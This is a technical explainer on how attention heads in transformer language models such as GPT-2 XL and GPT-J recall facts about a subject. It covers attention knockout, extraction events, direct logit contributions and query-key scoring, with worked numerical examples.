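# How attention heads extract facts about a subject: query-key and output-value analysis

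## What an attention head computes and how a fact prompt is processed

Factual recall is a language model's ability to complete a sentence with a fact that the sentence does not contain. Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", a model trained on enough text about technology companies predicts "Apple". The prompt does not mention Apple, so the link between the company and its owner has to come from the model's parameters, the numbers learned during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow, have studied such prompts closely, partly because they are short and their answers are easy to check.

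Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token's vector to another's.

The example comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). In standard terms, "Beats Music" is the subject, "is owned by" expresses the relation, and "Apple" is the attribute. A model predicts each next token from the vector at the token before it, so it must predict "Apple" at "by", the final position. Geva and colleagues count every token outside the subject as a relation token, so "by" is both part of the relation and the position where the model makes its prediction. When an attribute spans several tokens, they consider only the first, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

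They worked with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They took prompts that each model completes correctly from CounterFact, a public collection of fact prompts, using 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. Their results therefore describe only successful recall.

### The residual stream

The vector at each position starts as the embedding of its token, a fixed list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. Each layer then adds two things to it, the output of an attention sublayer and the output of an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. For position $i$ and layer $\ell$:

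$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Unrolling the equation shows that the last vector at "by" is the sum of the embedding of "by" and the outputs of every attention and MLP sublayer at that position. If something in that vector favours "Apple", it came from one or more of these terms, which a researcher can examine individually.

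Only attention moves information between positions. An MLP at "by" has access only to the vector at "by", not the one at "Music". Any information specific to Beats Music that the model uses in its prediction must therefore move from the subject to the final position through attention, either directly or through the tokens in between.

### The head equations

Stack the residual stream vectors of an $n$-token prompt as the rows of a matrix $X$, with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. A head has four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, turn a $d$-dimensional vector into a short query, key or value vector of length $d_{\text{head}}$. The fourth, $W_O$, turns a short vector back into one of length $d$. Textbooks present these as separate steps, but Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices only ever act in pairs:

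$$W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

With these, two lines describe the whole head. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, give them in this row-vector form (they write $W_{VO}$ for $W_{OV}$):

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_{QK} X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A X W_{OV}$$

The first line gives every pair of positions a score. For the final position $N$ and an earlier position $j$ the score is $x_N W_{QK} x_j^{\top}$, scaled down by the square root. A causal mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes later in the text than the position doing the attending, so no token receives information from its future. Softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The second line takes the weighted average of the vectors and passes it through $W_{OV}$.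 At the final position this comes to

$$\text{output}_N = \sum_{j \le N} A_{Nj}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The outputs of all heads in a layer simply add up to the attention term $a_N^{\ell}$ from the residual stream equation.

Both combined matrices are large but have low rank. In GPT-2 XL, $d$ is 1,600 and $d_{\text{head}}$ is 64, so $W_{OV}$ is a 1,600-by-1,600 matrix. Its rank is at most 64 because it is the product of a 1,600-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-1,600 matrix. The same holds for $W_{QK}$. One head can therefore read at most 64 dimensions of the subject's 1,600-dimensional vector, and its output lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. The combined matrices are tools for analysis, and models never multiply them out because that would waste computation.

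The equations also split the head's work between two matrices. $W_{QK}$ determines where the head reads, since it appears only inside the attention weights, while $W_{OV}$ appears only outside them and determines what the head writes once it attends to a given vector. To show that this split is legitimate, Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which we run the model once, record all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, each head is a linear function of the vectors it receives.

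In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject comes before the relation, so the causal mask keeps information about the relation out of the vector at "Music". For any one head, the product $x_{\text{Music}} W_{OV}$ is therefore the same whether the prompt continues with "is owned by" or "was founded in". The relation can change the attention weight, which scales the head's contribution from "Music", but it cannot change the content of that contribution. Elhage and colleagues saw the effect of this constraint in toy models with a single attention layer, where a head that raised the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also had to raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Deeper models are more flexible because many heads and later MLPs combine at the final position, but the constraint still applies to each head.

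The split between reading and writing also has limits. Earlier heads can change the vectors from which a later head forms its queries, keys and values, so a head's weights alone do not determine its behaviour in a deep model. The formula also leaves out rotary position encoding, which GPT-J and many newer models use. This encoding makes the score depend on the distance between two tokens as well as on their vectors.

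### Turning vectors into tokens

People can't read a vector of 1,600 numbers directly, but the model converts its last vector into token scores, called logits, by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $U$, which has one column per vocabulary token. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Vocabulary projection applies the same multiplication to an internal vector, such as the residual stream halfway through the model or the output of a single head, and lists the tokens that score highest. When the vector is a mid-layer residual stream, the technique is often called the logit lens.

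Geva and colleagues projected the vector at the last token of "iPod Classic" in GPT-2 XL onto the vocabulary. At layer 25, the top tokens include "Edition", "Ribbon", "Series" and "Mini", which would fit almost any kind of product name. By layer 35, they include "iPod", "Bluetooth", "Apple" and "iPhone".

Direct logit contribution uses the same matrix for a narrower purpose. Write $u_t$ for the column of $U$ that belongs to token $t$. Since the last residual vector is a sum, the logit of $t$ is a sum as well, with one term per component. The term for a given head is its output multiplied by $u_t$, and because a head's output is itself a sum over source positions, the term splits further:

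$$c_j(t) = A_{Nj}\, x_j W_{OV}\, u_t$$

This is the amount that one head adds to the logit of "Apple" by attending to one token. For example, with invented numbers, if a head puts 60% of its attention on "Music" and $x_{\text{Music}} W_{OV} u_{\text{Apple}}$ equals 5, it adds 3 to the logit of "Apple". This multiplies the odds of "Apple" over "Google" by about 20 if the head adds nothing to the logit of "Google", but leaves the odds unchanged if it adds 3 there too. For this reason, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, subtract the average over the vocabulary from the logits.

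Chughtai and colleagues introduced the split by source token for fact prompts, and it is now widely used. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses the same decomposition to compare the influence of two spans of a prompt. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, compute the underlying vectors, one per head and source token, in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The decomposition also identifies heads that can attend to a token such as "Music" and write something quite different. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) argues that methods which look only at attention miss these heads.

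Both techniques rest on approximations. The most awkward one concerns LayerNorm, the operation that rescales a residual vector before each sublayer reads it and once more before the unembedding:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own entries, while $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Everything except the division by $\sigma$ is linear, up to a constant, and can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices. Since $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, and hence on every component that wrote to it, the division can't be folded in. Researchers usually record $\sigma$ during the real run and treat it as a constant scale factor. The contributions then still add up to the model's actual logit, apart from constant terms, but they don't exactly predict the effect of removing a component's output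 from the sum, because that would also change $\sigma$.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error this introduces. They compared the direct logit contribution of every head in GPT-2 Small with its true direct effect on 1,000 passages of ordinary text. To get the true effect, they subtracted the head's output from the last residual vector and redid the normalisation. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the true effect. In a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the gap was zero. The 49% figure can't be used to correct results from GPT-2 XL on fact prompts, because GPT-2 Small is a twelfth the size and the passages were not fact prompts. But it does mean that small differences between heads on this measure are not very reliable.

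The other two approximations are simpler. First, most of these analyses drop bias terms, the constants that some layers add regardless of input. Second, vocabulary projection applies the matrix $U$ to vectors from early layers, although training fitted $U$ to the final layer's vectors. Early layers may well hold information in a form that $U$ does not translate, so an uninformative list of tokens at layer 5 is weak evidence that the information is absent.

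### From subject to answer in three steps

Geva and colleagues used these tools to develop an account of how the model gets from the prompt to "Apple". First, early MLP layers add information about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token, producing an enriched subject representation. Second, information about the relation moves to the final position. Third, attention heads in the upper layers attend from the final position to this enriched representation and write the attribute into the prediction.

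The evidence for the first step comes from the attributes rate. For each subject, they retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs, kept those that mention the subject by name, and collected their distinct tokens, excluding common words and very short fragments. This gave about 1,150 candidate tokens per subject for GPT-2 XL. They then projected the vector at the subject's last token to the vocabulary and took the top 50 tokens. The attributes rate is the share of those 50 that appear among the candidates. They chose the last token because it is the only subject position that can attend to the whole name.

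In the upper layers of GPT-2 XL, the rate at the last subject token comes close to 50%, compared with around 2% for tokens picked at random from the model's vocabulary of about 50,000. It is also well above the rates at the first subject token, the token after the subject, and the final position. The rate is much lower before the first layer, at 4.1% for the average of a subject's token embeddings and 19.3% on average for the best single token embedding.

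To find out what adds the information, Geva and colleagues zeroed the updates to the last subject token over ten consecutive layers at a time and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Cancelling the early MLP updates cut the rate by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%. They also found an MLP update at layer 20 that, for the subject Beats Music, promotes "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS". That example is hand-picked, but it shows the model promoting "Apple" at the subject token before it has processed any relation there.

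The attributes rate is a loose measure because it counts tokens that occur near the subject on Wikipedia, and many of those are associations rather than facts. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Some of the rise across layers could also come from the projection working better on later vectors, though Geva and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole trend. The 88% drop is harder to explain this way because both values being compared come from the same layer.

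It is less certain that early MLPs play this role in every model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran related tests on 17 models. They added noise to the subject's embeddings, restored the clean output of one module at a time, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. In GPT models and most Llama models, the early MLPs mattered most, as expected. In Qwen 2.5 models and the DeepSeek models built on them, early attention layers at the last subject token also mattered a great deal. Attention appeared to matter much less in a second test, where putting the noisy output back into the most influential layers of Qwen-2.5-1.5B reduced the restored effect by 84% for MLP layers but only 8% for attention layers. Choe and colleagues regard that test as too weak to suppress attention, and a third test, which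 zeroed whole blocks of layers, again showed a large role for early attention.

These results do not show that Qwen's attention layers store the facts. The last token of a name often does not identify anyone until attention has brought in information from the tokens before it. In an idealised example from *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026), a head must carry "Michael" to the position of "Jordan" before an MLP can recall that Michael Jordan plays basketball. Blocking early attention would damage recall in such a model even if its MLPs stored every fact. Choe and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest differences in how models split subjects into tokens as one possible cause.

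The second and third steps happen at the final position. When heads in the upper layers attend from "by" to "Music", the vector at "by" already carries information about ownership, which can affect how strongly each head attends to the subject through $W_{QK}$. The heads that attend to the subject then write $x_{\text{Music}} W_{OV}$ into the prediction. In 68% of their GPT-2 XL prompts, Geva and colleagues found an attention layer whose top projected token matched the model's answer. Popovič and Färber still describe recall in these three steps in 2026, but they add from later work that the answer is a sum of several partly independent contributions, some from heads that attend to the subject and others from heads that attend to the relation.

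## Evidence that attention layers bring the attribute to the final position

The last step of this account combines two claims. The first is that the model needs the final position to attend to the subject. The second is that this attention delivers the attribute itself, rather than information that later layers turn into the attribute. Geva and colleagues tested the first claim by blocking attention and the second by projecting each attention layer's output onto the vocabulary. Both experiments treat a layer as a whole, so every measurement in GPT-2 XL combines 25 heads.

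### Attention knockout

Attention knockout blocks one position from attending to another and measures the change in the prediction. It works the same way as the causal mask. To hide token $j$ from the final position $N$ in layer $\ell$, Geva and colleagues set

$$\text{score}^{\ell,h}_{Nj} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } h \text{ in layer } \ell$$

The rest of the model runs normally. In "Beats Music is owned by", blocking "by" from attending to "Music" still lets "is" and "owned" attend to it. If $p$ is the original probability of the predicted token and $\tilde{p}$ is its probability after the block, the result is the relative change $(\tilde{p} - p)/p$. For example, a fall from 0.50 to 0.20 is a 60% drop.

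Blocking attention in a single layer may have little effect, because the same information can move between positions in the layer before or after it. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked attention in a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the model one layer at a time.

Hiding the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Hiding the other tokens cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. This difference in layers is the main evidence that the relation reaches the final position before the subject does.

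Geva and colleagues repeated the test with windows of 1 to 21 layers and found the same two peaks, except that in GPT-2 XL, hiding the relation tokens in only one layer made no noticeable difference. This suggests that information about the relation arrives over several layers. Wider windows did more damage throughout, so the 60% figure depends partly on the chosen width and is better evidence of where the subject matters than of how much it matters.

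A finer version of the experiment, on GPT-2 XL, hid every subject token except one. The probability typically fell by 50% to 100% when the last subject token was hidden, but the prediction usually stayed the same when that token was the one left visible. In our example, this means that "by" must be able to attend to "Music" but not necessarily to "Beats", as we would expect if the model gathers its information about the company at the last token of the name.

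### The first-position bias

Part of the 60% drop in probability has nothing to do with the subject. Geva and colleagues noticed that hiding the first token of the prompt from the final position lowers the probability substantially, whatever that token is. Many of the prompts begin with the subject, so hiding the subject often hides the first position too. When they repeated the experiment but left the first position visible, the largest drop from hiding the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. The effect of hiding the other tokens also shrank, and in GPT-J it went from about 20% to under 5% across layers 5 to 20. Leaving the first position visible did not change which layers the peaks were in.

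When the prompt puts the relation before the subject, hiding the relation does more damage, and the damage spreads across nearly all layers. The bias also explains this, because the relation tokens now include the first position. Hiding the subject does the most damage in the same layers for both word orders.

A likely cause is the attention sink, the habit of many heads of placing most of their attention on the first token when they have nothing useful to read. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head can't simply switch itself off. If we hide a set of tokens $B$, softmax redistributes their share among the tokens that remain:

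$$A'_{Nj} = \frac{A_{Nj}}{1 - \sum_{b \in B} A_{Nb}}$$

Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the first token and 2% on "owned". If we hide the first token, the weight on "owned" rises to 10%, and the head writes five times as much from that token. The prediction can then suffer because heads that normally write little are writing more, even if the first token carried no information about the answer.

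*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-2 with Mamba models, which pass information along in a running state instead of using softmax attention. Mamba's computation can be rewritten as a table of token-to-token weights, but these do not have to sum to one, so setting one to zero leaves the others unchanged. On 672 CounterFact prompts that all the compared models answer correctly, GPT-2 showed the first-position bias and the Mamba models did not. Hiding the subject in the later middle layers lowered the probability of the answer in all the models. Redistribution therefore seems a poor explanation for the whole subject effect, although Mamba differs from a transformer in many other ways.

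A more direct fix for transformers is to set the attention weight to zero after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, did this in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, using questions whose answer is a name in the prompt. Removing attention to the name over eight layers caused few or no failures in the first half of the model and many in the second half. Late attention to an entity therefore matters even when the removed weight isn't redistributed, at least for copying. A side effect of this method is that the weights no longer sum to one and the head writes less in total.

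Either kind of block can also put a model in a state that it never reaches in normal use. In Mamba-1, Endy and colleagues stopped the last token from passing information to itself in the last nine layers, and the probability of the correct answer jumped to nearly 1 regardless of its starting value. They don't explain this result, but it is a good reason not to treat the size of a knockout effect as the amount of information removed.

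### Extraction events

Knockout shows that the final position needs something from the subject, but the missing ingredient could be the attribute or merely the subject's identity. To find out which, Geva and colleagues took the attention output $a_N^{\ell}$ that each layer adds at the final position and looked at its top token. Leaving out the final normalisation, they compared

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \; x_N^{L} u_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad t'_{\ell} = \arg\max_t \; a_N^{\ell} u_t$$

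Here $t^*$ is the token that the model predicts after its last layer $L$, and $t'_{\ell}$ is the token that attention layer $\ell$ promotes most. An extraction event occurs at layer $\ell$ when $t'_{\ell} = t^*$. In our example, an extraction event would require an attention layer to promote "Apple" more than any of the roughly 50,000 other tokens. The extraction rate is the share of prompts with an extraction event at a given layer or in at least one layer.

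Attention layers had at least one extraction event on 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J. These events occur in the same upper layers where hiding the subject does the most damage. Across all prompts, GPT-2 XL averaged 2.15 extracting layers per prompt and GPT-J averaged 1.9, so prompts with at least one event averaged about 3 in GPT-2 XL and 2.5 in GPT-J.

The same test on MLP layers gave 31.3% and 41%. In GPT-2 XL, an attention layer extracted the answer before an MLP layer did in 17.4% of cases, and only MLP layers extracted it in another 10.2%. These figures fit the 31.3% total best if they are shares of all prompts. In that case, about 78% of prompts have an extraction event in at least one attention or MLP layer, and 22% have none.

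Geva and colleagues then measured the attention rate again while hiding various tokens from the final position:

| Hidden from the final position | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| All subject tokens | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| All non-subject tokens, including the final position itself | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Only the final position itself | 39.4% | 46.7% |
| Everything except the last subject token and the final position | 44.4% | 34.8% |
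| Everything except the first token | 0% | 0% |

Blocking attention from the final position to the subject removes more than half of the events in both models, which links the two experiments. The layers that promote "Apple" mostly stop doing so when "by" can't attend to "Beats Music".

Still, in nearly 30% of prompts, an extraction event occurs even when the subject is hidden from the final position. Some information about the subject may have reached that position in earlier layers, leakage that Geva and colleagues list as a limitation. It could also travel through a token in between, for example if "owned" attends to "Music" and "by" then attends to "owned". And when a relation has only a few likely answers, the relation tokens may be enough to make the correct one the top prediction.

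The fifth row's results differ between the two models. In GPT-2 XL, leaving only the last subject token and the final position visible gives 44.4%, more than hiding either the subject or everything else, and Geva and colleagues conclude that the critical information is concentrated at these two positions. In GPT-J, the same condition gives only 34.8%, well below the 45.6% that remains when the final position can attend only to the subject tokens. The earlier tokens of the name may carry something useful in GPT-J. But the subject often opens the prompt, so keeping the whole name visible also tends to keep the attention sink visible. This could also explain the difference, and the table isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

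The last row is a rough check on chance. If attention outputs often ranked the model's answer first by chance, some events should remain when the final position can attend only to the first token, but almost none do.

### Two controls

To check whether attention layers select the attribute or only pass along the top token, Geva and colleagues looked up the attribute's rank in the projected subject representation at every extraction event. If "Apple" were already the top token in the vector at "Music", for example, a head could pass it along without selecting anything. The attribute's average rank was 999.5, compared with rank 1 (by definition) in the attention output, so the layer typically moves the attribute above many other candidates.

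This rules out simple forwarding as the general explanation, but we can't infer a typical attribute's rank from the average. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the average could be near 1,000 even if the attribute ranked first for 98% of subjects and last for the other 2%. The real distribution is surely less extreme. The rank also depends on the vocabulary projection $U$, while the heads read the subject vector through $W_{OV}$, so an attribute that ranks low under $U$ could still be easy for a head to extract.

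The other control tests whether the heads need the enriched subject representation or could find the attribute in a much earlier version of it. Geva and colleagues took the subject vectors from an early layer and fed them to the attention sublayers of all later layers in place of the current ones. They did this with the raw embeddings and with the vectors from layers 1, 5, 10 and 20. The extraction rate fell by up to 50%.

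The same substitution had a weaker effect at the non-subject positions, which helps rule out the possibility that the drop simply reflects a mismatch between layers. A head in layer 35 does not normally receive vectors from layer 5, but that is equally true at every position. With raw embeddings at the non-subject positions, the extraction rate was 0.05, and with vectors from layer 1 it was 0.59. The relation tokens therefore need little processing after the first layer, while the subject representation keeps improving for many more layers.

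Gradients, which estimate how strongly a small change at each position would affect the answer, show the same difference. Across the dataset, the subject tokens keep their influence until about two thirds of the way through the model, while the relation tokens lose most of theirs after the first few layers.

### Weak points of the extraction rate

The 68.2% describes only successful recall. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) examines both correct and wrong answers from LLaMA-3-8B, measuring the size of the vector that attention carries from the subject tokens to the last token. In the middle layers, this vector was large both for correct answers and for wrong answers that drew on the model's associations with the subject. It was smaller only for wrong answers that had little to do with the subject. A large vector therefore suggests that the model is using its associations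 with the subject, which may be false.

The definition also counts only the top token in a layer's output, so a layer that ranks "Apple" second to "Inc" doesn't qualify. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, call this criterion strict and suspect that it explains some of the variation they found between languages. But the criterion also ignores the size of the output. Multiplying a vector by 0.01 leaves its top token unchanged, so a layer that adds almost nothing to the logit of "Apple" can count as much as the layer that determines the prediction.

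Replacing the top-token test with a graded rank may not solve the problem. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) studied how visible a concept is at each layer of Qwen3.6-27B, which has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. On a percentile scale, ranks 1 and 25 differ by only 0.0001, so the measure barely registers changes near the top. Visibility peaked at layer 26 on that scale and at layer 41 on a logarithmic one. The task was different, but the result shows that the choice of measure can change the layer where a model appears to do something.

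Counting an event in any layer can also include heads that retrieve nothing from the subject. If several layers have together made "Apple" the leading token at "by", a later head that attends from "by" to itself can write "Apple" again, and this counts as an extraction event. The 39.4% in the table for hiding only the final position from itself is compatible with a fair amount of this repetition. It is also compatible with the final position supplying useful information about the relation, and with disruption from redistributed attention. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem by counting only the first layer where the match appears.

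The most serious objection concerns what a layer's output is. It is a sum over heads, and the top token of a sum need not be the top token of any of its parts. Take two heads with these invented contributions:

| | Apple | music | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head attending to the subject | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Head attending to the relation | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The layer extracts "Apple" under the definition, but neither head does so alone. One head promotes things connected with Beats Music and the other promotes companies. "Apple" ranks highest in their combined output because both heads promote it. Chughtai and colleagues argue that models recall facts largely by adding up such contributions. Observing an extraction event doesn't show whether heads combined in this way or a single head produced "Apple" by itself.

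A layer's summed output can also hide extraction. One head may rank "Apple" first, but the other 24 heads in its layer may outweigh it. And if the contributions are spread over several layers, the model can predict "Apple" even though no single layer ranks it first. GPT-2 XL may therefore process some of the 32% of prompts with no attention event in the same way as the rest.

A high extraction rate means that the answer appears in the output of an attention layer, whether the model recalled it or copied it from the prompt. *Unlocking the Future* (2024) measures the rate in Llama-2-7b-chat on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, and also finds higher rates for attention than for MLP layers. In this task, the model needs attention to look back at the state of the puzzle.

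Against these doubts, Fierro and colleagues found independent support for the timing of extraction events. They took the vector at the final position of one prompt, such as "The capital of France is", and inserted it at the same layer and position in another, such as "The language spoken in Germany is". If the vector holds the relation but not yet the answer, the model should apply the relation to the new subject and predict "Berlin". If the vector already holds the answer, the model should predict "Paris". As they moved to later layers, predictions switched from the new subject's answer to the original one, and for English the switch coincided with the peaks in the extraction rate. If the answer had been present earlier in a form that the vocabulary projection can't decode, "Paris" should have appeared earlier too. This check doesn't depend on the top tokens of intermediate vectors, but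 it can't show how many heads were involved.

### Newer and multilingual models

Several studies support the knockout result for the subject. Endy and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3 and Mistral models as in GPT-2. Lu and colleagues hid the subject in windows of six layers in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, and saw large drops in layers 10 to 20. Fierro and colleagues tested XGLM (7.5 billion parameters), EuroLLM (9 billion) and mT5-xl (3.7 billion) in several languages, and in each model the subject mattered most in the later layers.

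The order in which relation and subject arrive varies more across models. In Llama-3.2-3B, hiding the relation words hurts in the same range of layers as hiding the subject. Lu and colleagues picked out those words by hand instead of counting every non-subject token, so their curve isn't directly comparable with the original one. In EuroLLM and mT5, non-subject tokens matter most at two points, one early and one late, and in XGLM they remain important until the end. The relation generally arrives before the subject in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but apparently not in all transformers.

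Evidence about what attention layers contribute is more mixed. Using their first-match rule, Lu and colleagues found that attention layer 15 of Llama-3.2-3B is especially important for extracting answers to English prompts. It extracted the English answer less often on prompts in other languages, which is consistent with the model's lower accuracy in those languages. MLP layers played a prominent part in XGLM and EuroLLM, and Fierro and colleagues found that for most languages these layers were not just repeating what attention had already extracted. The exception was English, where attention layers did more of the extraction than MLP layers, as in GPT-2 XL. In mT5, which has a separate encoder, the attention layers that read from the encoder did most of the extraction.

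*Beyond Importance* (2026) swaps a layer's output in GPT-2 Small for its output on another prompt and measures how much the prediction changes. For attention layer 9, restricting the swaps to prompts about the same subject reduced the effect from 0.067 to 0.014, while restricting them to prompts with the same relation made little difference. The layer's output clearly depends on the subject. But if it picked out a different attribute for each relation, swaps between "X is a citizen of" and "X performs" should have mattered even when the subject stayed the same. In this layer, at least, attention seems to write much the same information about a subject whatever the relation.

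Attention plays a larger role in one of the most recent models tested, though on a task that isn't factual recall. Mazaheri gave Qwen3.6-27B passages and asked questions that required it to identify the passages' language. Transplanting only the attention output at layer 39 from another prompt had 85% of the effect of transplanting the whole residual stream vector. The MLP output at that layer worked in the opposite direction.

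In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) present the strongest evidence against attention as the main extractor. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and kept the cases where all three answers were correct. In the middle layers, the attention output at the last token mainly promoted the name of the subject. It slightly boosted the answers around layer 25, but their logits stayed close to zero. MLP layers promoted the answers far more strongly, from the middle of the model onwards. This suggests that attention carries the subject's identity to the final position, and the MLPs there supply the answers. Knockout alone can't distinguish this account from that of Geva and colleagues, because hiding the subject would damage the prediction under both.

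The two sets of results may differ partly because the questions differ. Attention promoted the answers more visibly for cities than for songs or films, and many CounterFact prompts ask for places, languages or companies. Song and film titles also often begin with a common word, so the first token may be weak evidence of whether attention has retrieved the right title.

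## How a head's query and key select the subject token

Heads have to attend from "by" to "Music" before they can deliver either "Apple" itself or only the identity of Beats Music. How much they attend depends on a score that $W_{QK}$ computes from the vectors at those two positions.

### One score from two vectors

In GPT-2 XL, the query $q = x_{\text{by}} W_Q$ and the key $k = x_{\text{Music}} W_K$ are lists of 64 numbers each, and the score is their dot product $q\,k^{\top}$ divided by 8. The score is high when the two lists have large entries of the same sign in the same positions.

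The knockout results suggest that by the upper layers, the vector at "by", which produces the query, includes information about the relation. The vector at "Music", which produces the key, can indicate that a company's name ends there, but the causal mask prevents it from including information from the later words about ownership. In a prompt like this one, the relation can therefore affect the score only through the query, while the subject's properties affect it mainly through the key.

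This also suggests why a head would favour "Music" over "Beats". The vector at "Music" can produce a key that marks companies, while the vector at "Beats" can draw on only one ambiguous word.

Each residual vector is a sum of earlier outputs, so the score is a sum over pairs of outputs, one from each position. For a head in layer 31 of GPT-2 XL, each vector has 61 terms: the embedding and two outputs from each of the 30 earlier layers. Leaving LayerNorm aside, this gives 3,721 pairs. Explaining why a head attends to a token is therefore harder than breaking down what it writes, because every term in the score involves two components.

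Elhage and colleagues use the term query composition for cases where an earlier head's output changes a later head's query. The LessWrong post *formalizing composition* defines key and value composition in the same way, for effects on a later head's keys and values. In our example, a head that moves ownership information from "owned" to "by" takes part in query composition with any later head whose query depends on that information. A head that moves information from "Beats" to "Music" can affect later keys and values. The outputs of early MLPs affect the attention score in the same way, although the terms refer only to heads.

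### A worked example

Suppose only two entries of the query and key matter. The key's first entry marks the end of a name and its second marks a company, so the key is (1, 1) at "Music" and (1, 0) at the end of "Kobe Bryant". The query's first entry is always 3, and its second is 2 if the relation concerns ownership and 0 otherwise. With the scaling already included, the score for "Music" is 3 + 2 = 5 in a prompt about ownership and 3 in any other prompt. The score for "Kobe Bryant" is 3 in both cases. The relation raises the score only if the key has the matching property, because each query entry is multiplied by the corresponding key entry.

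To see what this does to attention, put "Fact:" in front of the prompt, as Chughtai and colleagues do, so that the first token is not part of the subject. Then reduce the prompt to four tokens:

| | First token | Subject | Relation word | Final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, other relation | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Score, ownership relation | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
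| Attention weight | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Raising one score by $\Delta$ multiplies the odds of attending to that token by $e^{\Delta}$:

$$\frac{A'}{1-A'} = e^{\Delta}\,\frac{A}{1-A}$$

Here the odds rise from 1.8 to 13.4, but the weight grows by less than half because the head already attended mostly to the subject. If the subject had started with a score of 0, the same two points would have raised its weight from 0.08 to 0.40, nearly five times as much. A starting weight of 0.95 would have risen only to 0.99. The relation therefore most affects heads that would otherwise attend elsewhere.

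### What the relation can change

The relation can change the head's contribution from "Music" only through the attention weight. Suppose that, with an attention weight of 1, $x_{\text{Music}} W_{OV}$ adds 5 to the logit of "Apple" and 4 to that of "California". A weight of 0.64 reduces these increases to 3.2 and 2.6, and a weight of 0.93 reduces them to 4.7 and 3.7. "Apple" gets the larger increase at any positive weight, so this contribution can't favour the right answer to both "is owned by" and "is headquartered in".

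One way around this is gating, in which different heads write different attributes and the relation determines which of them attend to the subject. Imagine an owner head that adds 5 to "Apple" and 1 to "California" at full attention, and a location head that does the reverse:

| | Owner head's weight on subject | Location head's weight on subject | Apple | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is owned by", with gating | 0.93 | 0.08 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
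| "is headquartered in", with gating | 0.08 | 0.93 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| Either relation, without gating | 0.64 | 0.64 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Without gating, the two heads produce a tie that something else has to break. A head that attends to "owned" and adds 2 to every company name would be enough, giving "Apple" a lead of 5.8 to 3.8. The relation would then affect the answer through a separate contribution, without changing the subject's contribution.

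Gating could also let a model handle more kinds of attributes than it has heads. Chughtai and colleagues began studying factual recall partly to look for this, and they give a theoretical example with two heads and three attributes. Head X writes A + 2B − 2C and head Y writes A − 2B + 2C:

| Attribute needed | Active heads | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X and Y | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | X | 1 | 2 | −2 |
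| C | Y | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The right attribute ranks first each time, although neither head is dedicated to it. The scheme works only if the relation reliably switches heads on and off, and the fact prompts tested showed too little of this influence to support the scheme.

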